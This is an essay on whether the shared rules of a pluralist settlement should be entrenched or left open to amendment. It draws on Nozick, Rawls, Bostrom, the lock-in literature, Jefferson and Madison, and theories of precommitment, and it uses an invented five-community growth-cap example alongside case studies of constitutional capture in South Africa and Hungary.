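# Entrenching or amending the shared rules of a pluralist settlement

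## What are the shared rules, and why is it hard to decide whether they may change?

In a pluralist settlement, communities with different values coexist under a few shared rules. Each community keeps its own laws on matters such as property, worship and family life, and these may be as strict or unusual as its members like. The shared rules cover what communities may do to one another and what they may not do to a member who wants to leave. Federal constitutions are partial examples, since a federal government usually does much more than keep the peace between its parts. The religious truces that followed Europe's wars of religion are also partial examples.

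The founders of a pluralist settlement must decide whether later members may change the shared rules. Allowing changes means that a faction can rewrite the rules in its own favour, or that competition can gradually weaken them without anyone intending it, but forbidding changes makes the founders' mistakes permanent. Constitutional lawyers have long argued about this problem. Philosophers who design imaginary societies have faced it too, and their version is a simpler place to start.

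### A framework for many utopias

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of the minimal state, ends with the best-known philosophical description of a pluralist settlement. Nozick lists about three dozen people, among them Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha and Henry Ford, and finds it incredible that one kind of society could be best for all of them. He concludes that utopia has to be a framework in which people join, leave and found communities as they please, and in which nobody can impose a vision of the good life on anyone else. He adds that even if one best society existed, no one could design it in advance. People would have to find it by trying many communities and abandoning the bad ones.

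Nozick does not expect everyone to accept the framework. "Existential" utopians only want their own pattern of life to exist somewhere, and they can support the framework wholeheartedly. "Missionary" utopians want everyone to adopt their pattern but rely on persuasion, so they can accept it. "Imperialistic" utopians would use force, and they will oppose the framework as long as anyone disagrees with them. A central authority must therefore stop communities from invading and seizing one another, settle conflicts they cannot settle peacefully, and enforce each person's right to leave.

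The right to leave is complicated. Nozick asks what a person who leaves may take along, whether a community may hold on to someone it educated in return for a promise to stay, and how children can learn about other ways of life when their parents don't want them to. The answers matter because, in Nozick's model, a community counts as utopian when none of its members would rather belong to another that they think could last. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, points out that real people also stay because moving is difficult or because someone coerces them, so stability is a sign of satisfaction only where people can leave easily and without coercion. A settlement may therefore look stable even after its right to leave has stopped working.

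Nozick then asks whether some things about the framework are "inalterably fixed." He thinks a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery, though he notes that other writers disagree. But nobody may make that choice for someone else. By the same reasoning, no majority may vote to turn the framework into one that excludes ways of life by force. So the framework should stay voluntary permanently, while its details, including the form of the central authority, can still be improved. He suggests that different parts of a country might try slightly different frameworks and learn from each other.

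This division requires someone to decide whether a proposed change affects the framework's voluntary character or only a detail. Nozick says little about how to control whoever makes that decision, because he has nothing special to add to the existing literature on checks and balances. He also has no rule about growth. Communities in his framework grow and shrink, but the growth he has in mind comes from people choosing to join, and he does not discuss a community that outgrows its neighbours by manufacturing new members.

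### Why communities would keep to the rules

Whether a settlement can safely leave its rules open to amendment depends partly on why its communities obey them. Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, distinguishes two kinds of agreement among citizens of a modern democracy who hold conflicting religious, philosophical and moral doctrines. He thinks this diversity is permanent, because only oppressive state power could keep everyone agreed on a single doctrine.

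In a *modus vivendi*, each group accepts the common rules because they currently suit its interests. Rawls considers such an agreement fragile, even when a clever constitution supports it, because it depends on "a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies". In an overlapping consensus, the groups affirm the same conception of political justice on moral grounds, despite their different wider doctrines. A believer might support freedom of conscience because she thinks forced faith is worthless, while her secular neighbour supports it because he values autonomy. Their support doesn't depend on which of them is stronger.

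The difference matters for amendment because, under a *modus vivendi*, every shift in power gives the rising party a reason to reopen the terms. Rawls claims that support for an overlapping consensus survives such shifts, which would make an amendment procedure fairly safe. The essay *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation* denies that an overlapping consensus could secure this much stability. Rawls may also be too pessimistic about self-interest, since political scientists who model democracy as a bargain between self-interested parties have found conditions under which the bargain survives a shift in power.

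Whether very different communities can reach an overlapping consensus is still disputed, but a settlement between them should probably not depend on it. Rawls builds his shared conception of justice from ideas already implicit in the public culture of a democratic society, and he concedes that an overlapping consensus is not always possible. Communities with separate histories, or whose members are different kinds of creature, may have no such ideas in common.

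### Why tolerance is not enough

A pluralist settlement can still fail even if nobody attacks anybody and everyone may leave. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, described one way this could happen in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He observed that much of what gives life its meaning, such as humour, love, play and art, rests on dispositions that helped our ancestors to reproduce. Nothing guarantees that these dispositions will keep doing so. Competition to reproduce is weak at present, because people do not try to have as many descendants as they can and because children take a long time to make and raise. "Uploads", minds copied from a brain into a computer, would escape both limits. They could copy themselves almost at once, and their population might double in days.

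Bostrom describes two ways this could go badly. Uploads might hand over their mental functions one by one to specialised modules, because doing their own arithmetic and making their own decisions would be less efficient, until a rich and busy economy contained nobody conscious. Or the workers might remain conscious but do only repetitive toil. In either case, the agents who drop what we value grow faster than those who keep it, so they come to dominate even though they begin as a small minority.

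None of this requires violence. The slower agents might lose their resources and die out, or they might keep their numbers while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards zero. Bostrom counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because the fast growers would consume space and matter that others could have put to better use. His paper does not discuss the further problem that, in a settlement where amendments are decided by votes in proportion to population, a community that loses its share of the population also loses its say over the rules.

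Bostrom thinks we cannot prevent this by stopping such agents from ever arising, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves given the chance, and learning and self-improvement would keep producing new types anyway. Leaving the matter to individual choice would not work either, partly because the survival of valued ways of life is a public good, so each person hopes others will provide it. The remaining option is to change incentives through taxes, subsidies and bans on the most dangerous types. But a single country that did this would slow itself down and fall behind neighbours that did not. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could manage it, meaning a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. A singleton could be a world government, a stable alliance or even a widely shared moral code that included its own enforcement, and it could leave its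 inhabitants mostly alone.

Bostrom claims only that we have no strong reason to assume evolution won't take this course. His remedy, a singleton, could be a world state, and in a footnote Rawls accepts Kant's view that a world state would become an oppressive autocracy or suffer constant civil strife. Bostrom's looser forms of singleton may escape that objection, but they would still lack outside competitors. That lack lets a singleton hold selection in check, but it also leaves no outside competitor to expose the singleton's errors.

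Even so, the argument gives a settlement good reason to have a rule on growth alongside its rules on force and exit, at least if some of its members can copy themselves. A growth rule restrains the very communities that would gain most from abolishing it. Bostrom sees this, and says his singleton must arrange its internal affairs so that no challenge to its constitution can arise.

### Entrenchment, capture, drift and lock-in

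The *amendment rule* governs changes to the other rules. Australia's constitution, for example, changes only by a referendum that wins a majority of voters nationwide and a majority in most states. *Entrenchment* means making a rule harder to change than ordinary law. Its strongest form is the *eternity clause*, which bars any amendment to part of a constitution. Germany's Basic Law has one that protects its fundamental principles. An amendment rule does not always protect itself. New Zealand's Electoral Act requires a three-quarters vote in Parliament or a referendum to change the voting age, but it does not entrench the section that sets this requirement, so a simple majority in Parliament could repeal that section first.

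Open rules can go wrong in two ways. In *capture*, a group deliberately changes or takes over the shared rules for its own advantage. In *drift*, the rules gradually weaken, in the text or in practice, without anyone planning it, as when a tribunal reads the word "attack" a little more narrowly each decade. *Selection* often underlies both. It is the process by which communities that grow faster come to make up more of the population, whatever they value.

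People use the term *lock-in* loosely, so this report adopts the definition that Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). The paper, from the research organisation Forethought, studies how advanced AI could make institutions extremely durable. A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a given time if it was notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities still having a non-trivial probability. Human extinction is one of their examples. "Global value lock-in" is the special case in which all powerful actors end up with values from a much-reduced set and are very unlikely ever to adopt others.

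Lock-in concerns the range of likely outcomes, while entrenchment concerns a legal procedure. A rule may be legally open to amendment and still be locked in, because the people with the power to change it never will. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill regards such cases as central to lock-in. He adopts the 2023 definition and adds that no sharp line separates lock-in from weaker forms of lasting influence. An eternity clause, though legally entrenched, locks in very little if an army can later overthrow it.

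### Both horns

Shared rules that can change are exposed to capture and drift. Capture may well be permanent, because a faction that controls the amendment rule can use it to change the rules in its favor and then to block further amendments. But if the shared rules cannot change, the settlement is stuck with its founders' mistakes, including those no one could have recognized at the time. Both choices risk lock-in, so keeping every rule open to change is less cautious than it appears.

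Founders could once take some comfort in knowing that their rules were unlikely to last forever, because rulers died, the next generation wanted other things, and new technology upset old arrangements. MacAskill argues that these sources of change may disappear, because digital minds need not die, the people who make them can choose their values, and AI systems might one day enforce a constitution indefinitely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that very stable institutions could be an existential risk if they served badly chosen and inflexible values, but that some kinds of stability may be crucial for humane values or liberal democracy to survive.

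MacAskill had already stated the dilemma more sharply in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he suggests that preventing values from being locked in may require locking in some institutions. The makers of A Happier World, a video channel with a series about the book, readily accept this paradox: "Making sure values don't get locked in means locking in values like these." They mean reason, reflection and empathy. They also recommend free speech, freer migration and self-governing "charter cities" that try out different ideologies.

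A pluralist settlement can, up to a point, fix a few shared rules without contradiction so that everything else stays free. Nozick's permanently voluntary framework has the same structure. But it is hard to choose which rules to fix. Free movement and open debate are not neutral between all ways of life, and a community that depends on shielding its children from outside ideas will see them as someone else's values presented as shared rules. The founders may also leave out an essential rule or include a harmful one, and anyone with the power to correct these mistakes could also use it to corrupt the rules.

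### Five communities and a growth cap

An example makes it possible to compare procedures later on. It is invented, and the numbers have no source; they are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Five communities, A to E, live under four shared rules:

1. No community may attack another.
2. Anyone may leave any community.
3. No community's population may grow by more than 10% a year.
4. A common tribunal settles disputes about the other three rules.

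Communities A, B, C and D start with 90% of the population between them and grow at 2% a year. Community E, whose members are digital minds, starts with the other 10% and grows at the cap of 10% a year. For simplicity, nobody migrates, so all growth comes from births or copying. A population doubles in about 35 years at 2% and in a little over seven at 10%. E would outnumber the other four combined in the thirtieth year, even if every community kept every rule.

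E now asks for a higher cap. The other communities have reason to be afraid, because if E could double every ten days, a rate within the range Bostrom imagines for uploads, it would match their present numbers in about a month. But E also has a case. The cap binds only E among the five communities, since human births could hardly reach 10% a year, and perhaps the founders picked the figure without much thought for minds like E's. If E's members are conscious and live well, the cap prevents a great many good lives.

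The request might be the first step of a takeover or a fair complaint about a bad rule, and E would probably word it the same way in either case. None of the four rules covers amendments, so they don't determine who should answer the request or by what vote.

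## What entitles founders to bind those who come later?

Suppose that community E waits thirty years before it asks for a higher growth cap. By then its population will have grown more than seventeenfold, so at least 94% of its members will have come into existence since the founders chose the 10% cap. In the other four communities, most of those who accepted the rules will be old or dead. E's members might fairly wonder why a bargain between other people should bind them. Thomas Jefferson thought that such a bargain does not bind anyone for long, and he tried to calculate when it lapses.

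### Jefferson's nineteen years

*Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* dates from September 1789, when Jefferson was the American minister in Paris and the French were drafting a constitution. He starts from a premise he considers self-evident, "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that the living may use it and enjoy what it yields but do not own it. Jefferson believed nobody had yet asked whether one generation may bind another, but his premise was old. Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, says it was a cliché by Jefferson's day and finds it among the opponents of Robert Filmer, a defender of absolute monarchy.

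Jefferson's main example is debt. A man's hold on his land ends when he dies. If he could charge the land with debts that outlived him, he might consume several generations' income in his lifetime, and the land would then belong to the dead. Heirs pay a dead man's debts only because their society's law makes this a condition of inheriting. No such law binds one generation to pay another's debts. If Louis XV's contemporaries had borrowed from Genoa until the interest took all the rents of France, their children would not have to hand France to the Genoese. Jefferson concludes that one generation is to the next "as one independant nation to another", and that it may contract only the debts it can pay within its own time.

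To measure that time, Jefferson first imagines a generation whose members are all born on the same day, come of age at 21 and die together 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he lets a decision bind until most of the adults alive when it was made have died. The French naturalist Buffon had published a table of the ages at which 23,994 people died, and Jefferson imagines a society in which that many people are born every year and die at those ages. Its population stays at 617,703, of whom 348,417 are over 21.

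Let N(x) be the number of people older than x. Because the population is constant, the adults of today who are still alive in t years will be exactly the people who are then older than 21 + t. The term ends when they are half of the original adults:

N(21 + t) = ½ × N(21) = ½ × 348,417

Jefferson would let founders bind those who come later for 18 years and 8 months, which he rounds up to 19 years. The term is the median age of the adults, a little under 40, minus 21. It is a rough compromise, because someone who turns 21 the day after a vote must live with the result for 19 years, and by the end of the term about half of the adults will have had no say in it.

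Jefferson then applies the limit to government. He argues that the living are masters of their own persons as well as of the earth, so every constitution and every law "naturally expires" after 19 years, and anyone who enforces it longer does so by force and without right.

Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, a survey of what political values imply for the distant future, report Ludvig Beckman's objection that present governments cannot rule future people at all, because future people can change the laws. Jefferson had already answered this objection. He argued that the power to repeal a law would be as good as an expiry date if the majority could always get its way "fairly and without impediment", but representation is unequal, factions take over public councils and bribery corrupts them. A law that lapses by itself is therefore easier to escape than one that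 somebody must repeal. Beckman's argument also does not justify an eternity clause, because such a clause forbids the repeal he relies on.

### Madison's reply

James Madison, who had done much to shape the US Constitution and now sat in Congress, answered Jefferson in February 1790. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, he calls the idea a great one but argues against most of it. He divides a society's acts into constitutions, laws containing stipulations that the legislature may not revoke, and ordinary laws.

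Madison's objections to expiring constitutions are practical. A government revised often would lose the "prejudices in its favor" that come with age. Each revision would create factions that might not otherwise exist. If the society failed to renew its government in time, it would be left without one.

Madison answers Jefferson's view of irrevocable obligations, such as public debts, with an argument of principle. Nature gives the living the earth only in its natural state. The dead also left improvements, and whoever enjoys these takes on the charges that came with them. A debt incurred to repel an invader benefits people who are not yet born, and nineteen years may not be enough to repay it. Madison's test is that the living must not owe more than their predecessors advanced to them. He admits that few of the burdens nations have inherited would pass it.

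His objection to letting ordinary laws expire is again practical. Most property rights depend on these laws, so property would lose value as each expiry date approached, and people would fight over whether to revive the old distribution or replace it. The clever and enterprising would profit from the uncertainty at everyone else's expense.

Madison can justify binding later generations only through the doctrine of tacit assent, under which people accept established laws unless they expressly dissent. Jefferson would struggle to do without it too, because his plan to renew the constitution every nineteen years relies on majority votes. Madison argues that a majority's right to bind a minority comes from an earlier agreement, not from nature, and that in strict theory this agreement needed everyone's consent. If newcomers are bound only by rules they have expressly accepted, as Jefferson's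 principle implies when taken strictly, each new adult would have to accept majority rule in person before any majority vote could bind them, including the vote to renew the constitution.

This is a strong reply to Jefferson but a weak defence of any particular rule. Madison infers assent from silence, but silence is weak evidence of assent when leaving is difficult, as Bader observed of people who stay in a community. In any case, E has asked for a change, so tacit assent is no reason to refuse.

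### How often to reopen the rules

Two years before this exchange, during the campaign to ratify the US Constitution, Madison had defended a middle course. In *The Federalist 43* (1788), he praises the Constitution's amendment rule, under which three quarters of the states must ratify a change. He says the rule guards against both "extreme facility", which would make the Constitution too changeable, and "extreme difficulty", which might perpetuate its known faults. He states the founders' dilemma very well but doesn't explain why three quarters is the right fraction.

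*The Federalist 49* (1788), which most scholars attribute to Madison, discusses how often constitutional questions should go back to the people. Jefferson had drafted a constitution for Virginia under which any two of the three branches, each by a two-thirds vote, could call a convention to alter the constitution or correct breaches of it. Madison agrees that the people should be able to decide such questions on "certain great and extraordinary occasions", but he objects to regular appeals to them.

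One of his reasons is that frequent appeals to the people would wear away the respect that institutions gain with time, because every appeal suggests that the government has some defect. He says a "nation of philosophers" could manage without that respect, but that no such nation exists. The same respect also protects bad rules, and it may be weak in a pluralist settlement, whose communities revere different pasts.

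He worries more about public passions. Americans had written their existing constitutions under a common danger, with great confidence in their leaders and little party spirit, and he does not expect such conditions to return. His greatest objection is about who would decide constitutional disputes. These would usually set the legislature against the weaker branches, but legislators have the most friends among the public, so they would win most of the seats in a convention and be "parties to the very question to be decided by them."

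That last objection applies fully to the growth cap, since every voter in the settlement belongs to a community with a stake in it. But it also applies to the founders who set the cap. They were parties to the question too, and most of them belonged to communities that would never feel its effects.

### Ulysses and his crew

Another defence of entrenchment treats the binding as voluntary. People who expect to be tempted may sensibly restrict their own choices in advance, and on this view a whole people does so through a constitution. Theorists call this *precommitment*. Their favourite example is Ulysses. He wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged for release. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), the political theorist Jon Elster quotes Spinoza's use of the story. Spinoza treats a kingdom's fundamental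 laws as the king's permanent decrees, so ministers who refuse an order that breaks those laws are still obeying the king.

Elster had developed the comparison himself in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) but later changed his mind about constitutions. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to a later book, Elster (2000) gives much of the credit to his friend Jens Arup Seip, a historian, who had remarked that people in politics try to bind others and never themselves. Elster finds this too stark, though closer to the truth than the idea that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. He notes that even Ulysses put wax in his rowers' ears. In *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies*, a later essay about legislatures that write constitutions, Elster (2009) says that neither self-binding nor binding others is an adequate account, although each captures part of what happens.

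In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, the legal theorist Stephen Holmes (1988) defends constitutional limits by arguing that some inherited rules make self-government possible. He is answering Rousseau's complaint that it is absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future. Voters can choose a government only if rules already settle who may vote and how votes are counted, so fixing those rules gives later majorities a power they would otherwise lack. Holmes (2012) uses a similar point against the Ulysses analogy in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*. Ulysses was already a captain with an obedient crew when he gave his order, whereas a people has no captain and cannot decide anything, including whether to bind itself, until it has a decision rule that no vote of its own could have produced.

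Holmes's argument works for a narrow class of rules. The five communities need a tribunal and some way of amending the rules before they can act together, but they don't need a 10% growth cap for that. Even where a group must have some rule, it need not keep the same one forever. A country needs an electoral system, for example, but it can replace one system with another and go on governing itself.

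In *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron rejects the comparison of later citizens to sailors under a spell, because people who want to change an inherited rule often disagree with it in good faith. Ulysses knew in advance that his later wish would be a mistake, and he thanked his crew afterwards, but founders have no such knowledge about their successors. If E's members have thought carefully about the cap and consider it unjust, holding them to it means siding with the founders in a dispute rather than rescuing anyone from weakness. Voters do sometimes panic, and Waldron's objection leaves room for a waiting period that would let a panic pass, but much less room for a permanent ban.

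In *Democracy and Legal Change* (2007), the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues that entrenchment has often protected privilege. The US amendment rule contains two plausible examples. It protects each state's equal vote in the Senate, and until 1808 it protected the import of slaves. Madison supposes that the states most attached to equal votes insisted on the first exception. He says only that the second must have had the same motives as "the privilege defended by it". The enslaved people whom that privilege harmed had no part in the bargain. This record shifts some of the burden of proof to whoever wants to entrench a rule, though it doesn't show that every entrenched rule protects a privilege.

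The analogy also has a practical gap. *Parchment and Politics*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, asks what could play the part of the ropes, and treats it as a puzzle that powerful politicians ever obey constitutional limits that block their immediate interests. The puzzle is a little easier between communities, because each has neighbours who want it to keep its word.

### Rules as promises to other parties

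Jefferson was concerned with what one generation of a society owes to the next. The rules of a pluralist settlement also create obligations between communities that exist side by side. If community A promises not to attack B, B may disband its army because of that promise. A's grandchildren can hardly claim after nineteen years that the promise died with their grandparents. By Madison's reasoning about what the living owe the dead, the grandchildren have inherited the peace, so they must accept its conditions. In *The Federalist 43*, he also mocks the doctrine that a change of government has "the magical effect" of dissolving a society's moral obligations.

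Elster's retreat is less of a problem for a settlement that works like a treaty, because each party to a treaty means to bind the others and accepts limits on itself in return. Accepting limits can also attract partners. Holmes observes that a government which binds itself to repay its debts attracts lenders and can borrow more cheaply. Similarly, a small community may be willing to join a settlement only if the larger ones cannot later vote away its protection.

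But a promise binds only until the person who received it releases the promisor. The argument from promises therefore supports a ban on changing a rule without the consent of those it protects, but not a ban on changes they all accept. The Senate exception has this form, since a state can lose its equal vote only if it consents. An eternity clause forbids even changes that everyone accepts, so no promise between the communities could fully justify it.

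The drawback of requiring consent is that every protected party gets a veto. If E promised the other four to grow slowly, any one of them could refuse to raise the cap, for good reasons or bad. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, required every state to agree to an amendment. The Constitution that replaced them took effect among the ratifying states once nine of the thirteen had approved it. Madison defends this by arguing that requiring unanimity would have subjected the interests of all to "the caprice or corruption of a single member." He appeals to self-preservation, and then more cautiously to the law of treaties, under which one party's breach of any article allows the others to declare the whole treaty void.

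That second justification would be dangerous in a pluralist settlement. If B once obstructed a member who wanted to leave, A could treat the ban on attack as void and invade. A settlement whose rules are treated as promises should therefore specify that a breach requires a remedy but does not void the other promises. E also has a better argument than breach. It can accept Madison's view that the living owe the dead for the benefits they inherit, but claim that its later members give up more under the cap than they gain from the peace.

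The right to leave is a different sort of promise because the communities owe it to individual people. If all five governments agreed to abolish it, they would be releasing one another from a promise they had made to those individuals.

### Founders who do not die

Jefferson's limit depends on the founders dying, so if they are digital minds that never die, their constitution could last forever by his own test. His account of property fails too, because land that returns to society only when its holder dies would never return. The Ulysses analogy fits such founders better than it fits any human nation, because those who made the rules would still be living under them, but it still doesn't cover newcomers, who did not bind themselves.

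This change doesn't affect Jefferson's deeper claim that people get their right to govern themselves from nature and not from their predecessors. That claim applies equally to people whose predecessors are still alive. His imaginary society has a constant population, so newcomers make up half of the adults on the day when half of the original adults have died. A limit based on the newcomers' share of adults would therefore keep his point even if no one died. In the five-community example, the total population doubles during the twentieth year, so newcomers outnumber founders from then on even if every founder is still alive. Within E alone, this happens much sooner.

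A community that can copy itself has some control over such a limit. If the rules lapsed once newcomers became a majority, E could bring the date forward by growing faster, so the expiry rule would reward the growth that the cap is meant to restrain. A copy of a founder also remembers agreeing to the rules. If that memory counts as consent, E can instead put off the date forever by copying its founders.

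Undying founders also weaken Beckman's argument that future people are free to repeal what they inherit. Suppose an amendment needs three quarters of the votes and the founders vote together. In a community that grows by 2% a year and loses nobody, they could block every change for about seventy years. Schmidt and Barrett mention the economist Bryan Caplan's related fear that life extension could help dictators keep power for a very long time, and MacAskill's argument about undying digital minds supports a similar conclusion. Living founders could at least tell the tribunal what they meant by "attack" or "growth", but they would then be interpreting a bargain to which they were parties, which is what Madison feared from legislators in a convention.

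## How do groups capture rules that can be amended?

If founders cannot bind their successors forever, they have to leave some procedure for changing the rules, and a group that wants to take over can use it too. David Landau, an American law professor, named this kind of takeover in *Abusive Constitutionalism* (2013). The term means using constitutional amendment or replacement to erode a democratic order. Landau thinks military coups have fallen out of favour, so would-be autocrats use subtler legal changes to make themselves hard to remove and to disable the courts or fill them with allies. Elections continue, but the country becomes much less democratic.

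Landau's definition covers only democracies, but the technique can also work in a settlement between communities that isn't democratic, because it needs only a protected rule and a lawful way around the protection. Governments in South Africa, Hungary and El Salvador each found such a way, though their amendment rules were quite different.

### South Africa, 1951 to 1956

The South Africa Act of 1909, a British statute, was the country's first constitution. In the Cape Province it preserved the right of qualified Coloured men (the official term for people of mixed descent) to vote on the same roll as white men. Under section 35, Parliament could remove Cape voters from the roll because of their race only if two thirds of all members of both houses agreed in a joint sitting. Section 152 gave section 35 and itself the same protection, so Parliament could not first lower the threshold by an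 ordinary vote. The threshold did not protect the Cape's Black voters, whom a joint sitting removed from the common roll in 1936 by 169 votes to 11.

The National Party came to power in 1948 on a programme of apartheid, but it did not hold two thirds of the seats in Parliament. In 1951 it used simple majorities in each house to pass an act that moved Coloured voters to a separate roll. The government's lawyers argued that Parliament had become fully sovereign in 1931, when Britain gave up its power to legislate for the dominions, and that a sovereign parliament could ignore section 35. In March 1952 the country's highest court unanimously rejected this argument, holding that, for this purpose, "Parliament" meant the two houses sitting together and reaching a two-thirds majority.

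Parliament then passed another act by simple majority, making its own members a "High Court of Parliament" with power to overrule the judges. The judges struck down that act too, because the new body was only Parliament under another name. The National Party won a larger majority in 1953 but still fell short of two thirds in joint sittings that year and the next.

In 1955 the government stopped trying to win over existing members and enlarged the Senate instead. The entrenched sections did not cover the Senate's size, so an ordinary act could increase it from 48 members to 89. The act also changed how senators were chosen, so that the party with a majority in a province could take all of that province's elected seats. The number of National Party senators rose from about 30 to 77. A joint sitting now had 248 members, including the 159 in the lower house, so a two-thirds majority required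 166. The party had 171, including its 94 members in the lower house.

In the same year, a new act required eleven judges of the court to hear cases about the validity of statutes, and the government appointed more judges to reach that number. In early 1956 a joint sitting validated the 1951 act by the required two-thirds majority, removed the protection of the Coloured vote and barred courts from reviewing almost any other statute. The enlarged court upheld the scheme in November by ten votes to one. The majority reasoned that Parliament had the power to reshape the Senate and that its motive made no difference. Oliver Schreiner, the only dissenter, thought that a Senate created to produce a two-thirds majority was not the kind of house that the entrenched sections referred to.

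Schreiner had the better account of what the protection was for, but his test would be hard to apply. Legislatures change their own size for many reasons, and a court that has to judge motives will sometimes block honest reforms.

### Hungary from 2010

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its Christian Democratic ally, KDNP, won about 53% of the party-list vote and 263 of the 386 seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament. This one election gave them a two-thirds majority, so they didn't need to create new members.

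The constitution then in force formally dated from 1949, but negotiators from the communist regime and the opposition had rewritten most of it in 1989. Article 24(3) allowed two thirds of all members of parliament to amend it (*Constitution of the Republic of Hungary*, 1949, ICL English edition). In 1995 parliament added Article 24(5), which required a four-fifths vote to adopt the rules for preparing a new constitution. The governing coalition held 72% of the seats, so this paragraph stopped it from writing a new constitution without the opposition.

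But the new paragraph could be deleted by an ordinary amendment, which took 258 votes, even though complying with the paragraph took 309. On the usual account, the new majority deleted it in July 2010. It may already have lapsed with the parliament that wrote it, since ICL's edition, which gives its status as 2003, leaves 24(5) blank. Either way, the paragraph did not stop 263 members from writing a constitution by themselves.

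Hungary's parliament adopted a new constitution, called the Fundamental Law, on 18 April 2011, by 262 votes to 44 with one abstention (D&T, *New constitution passed*, 2011). The Socialists and the green party LMP boycotted both the drafting and the vote, arguing that the government wanted to entrench its own power. Osvat and Osvat (2011) give the government's side. Orbán had talked about a new constitution during the campaign, and his opponents had warned between the two rounds of voting that a two-thirds majority would produce one. Voters may well have known to expect a new constitution, but nearly half of them had chosen other parties, which is a weak mandate for one party to write the rules for everybody.

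The majority changed the Constitutional Court as well as the constitution. Halmai explains in *Dismantling Constitutional Review in Hungary* (2018) that the negotiators of 1989 had deliberately made the court an extremely powerful counterweight to the executive. In 2010 the new majority took control of the committee that nominated judges, on which each party had previously had an equal voice. When the court struck down a retroactive tax that autumn, parliament amended the constitution to remove most of the court's power over budget and tax laws. In 2011 it enlarged the court from eleven judges to fifteen.

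According to The Orange Files' *The Constitutional Court*, Fidesz and KDNP eventually had nominated all fifteen sitting judges and elected eleven of them without votes from any other party. They needed LMP's votes to elect the other four in November 2016 because they had lost their two-thirds majority in by-elections. That year the court also endorsed the government's claim that Hungary's "constitutional identity" entitled it to refuse asylum seekers the European Union wanted to relocate there. Halmai (2019), in *Transitional Constitutional Unamendability?*, describes the ruling as a rubber stamp.

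Fidesz also tried to protect its policies from later governments. The Fundamental Law reserved many subjects for "cardinal" laws, which parliament can pass or change only with two thirds of the members present. iDNES.cz's *Volby v Maďarsku 2026* (2026) lists courts, elections, local government and parts of the tax system among these subjects, and adds that they can include family policy and media regulation. Molnár writes in *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét* (2026) that Fidesz made several hundred cardinal laws. Bánkuti and Scheppele write in *Hungary’s Illiberal Turn* that the government gave itself "maximum room for maneuver" while entrenching its power, its policies and its people. A party that defeated Fidesz but won only an ordinary majority would have had to govern under Fidesz's laws, as interpreted by Fidesz's judges.

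### What happened to the entrenched laws in 2026

On 12 April 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Fidesz with 54% of the vote and 141 of 199 seats, eight more than the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, points out that Fidesz had won almost the same share of seats with the same share of the vote in 2022. The electoral system that had helped Fidesz entrench its laws now helped Tisza win enough seats to remove them.

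Tisza's first amendment, in June, limited prime ministers to eight years in office. Gândul's *Parlamentul maghiar a adoptat un amendament constituțional* reports a vote of 135 to 50. The limit counts service since May 1990, and Orbán is the only person it currently excludes.

A much broader amendment followed on 13 July. Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării* gives the vote as 139 to 6, with Fidesz and KDNP absent, and describes the main changes:

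- fewer laws need a two-thirds majority
- the Constitutional Court may again rule on budget and tax matters
- constitutional judges must retire at 70
- nobody may stand for parliament after twelve years as a member or three elections to it
- the term of the sitting president, Tamás Sulyok, ends the day after the amendment takes effect.

Molnár reported in June that the laws on land, the central bank and the State Audit Office would be among those to lose their cardinal status, so a future government could change them with a simple majority. Fidesz had protected these laws from ordinary majorities but could not protect them from another party with a two-thirds majority.

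The court did not stop the amendment. Most of its judges held that they had no power to review one, as 444's *Lezárult a NER újabb fejezete* (2026) reports. A Fidesz amendment of 2013 had restricted the court to checking procedure. President Sulyok submitted his own questions to the court, but it dropped the case because so many judges withdrew. On 18 July, he signed the amendment that removed him, according to Euronews' *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026). Five of the fifteen judges also left as a result of the amendment, including the court's president, Péter Polt, a former chief prosecutor who had once belonged to Fidesz. Fidesz refused to nominate anyone to the vacancies. The nationalist party Mi Hazánk proposed five candidates, but the parliamentary committee backed only Tisza's candidates, as the pro-Fidesz broadcaster HírTV reports in *Toroczkai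 László* (2026).

The pro-Fidesz daily Magyar Nemzet argues in *Magyar Péternek a jog csak a politika szolgálóleánya* (2026) that these rules are retroactive and aimed at particular people. By its count, the twelve-year limit will disqualify half of the opposition's current members from the 2030 election and nobody from Tisza. Less partisan critics share some of its concerns. Digi24 quotes Human Rights Watch, which found the changes reminiscent of the Fidesz era, and Amnesty International, which said Sulyok had a right to a fair procedure. It also reports that András Baka, a former Supreme Court president whose term the Orbán government cut short, considers the changes justified if they open the way to a new constitutional order.

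We cannot tell from the vote count whether this was capture or repair. Dixon and Landau (2022), in *Healing Liberal Democracies*, observe that governments erode and restore democracies through the same mechanisms, including formal amendment. In a book that Tushnet (2021) reviews, they propose judging a change by its effect on a "minimum core" of democracy: free and fair elections with real competition between parties, the political rights these require, and independent institutions to watch over them.

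By that test, returning laws to ordinary majorities and restoring the court's powers count as repair. The term limits are harder to defend, since they narrow the voters' choice and don't seem to disadvantage their authors for now. Replacing the judges could count as repair or capture, depending on how independent the new ones are.

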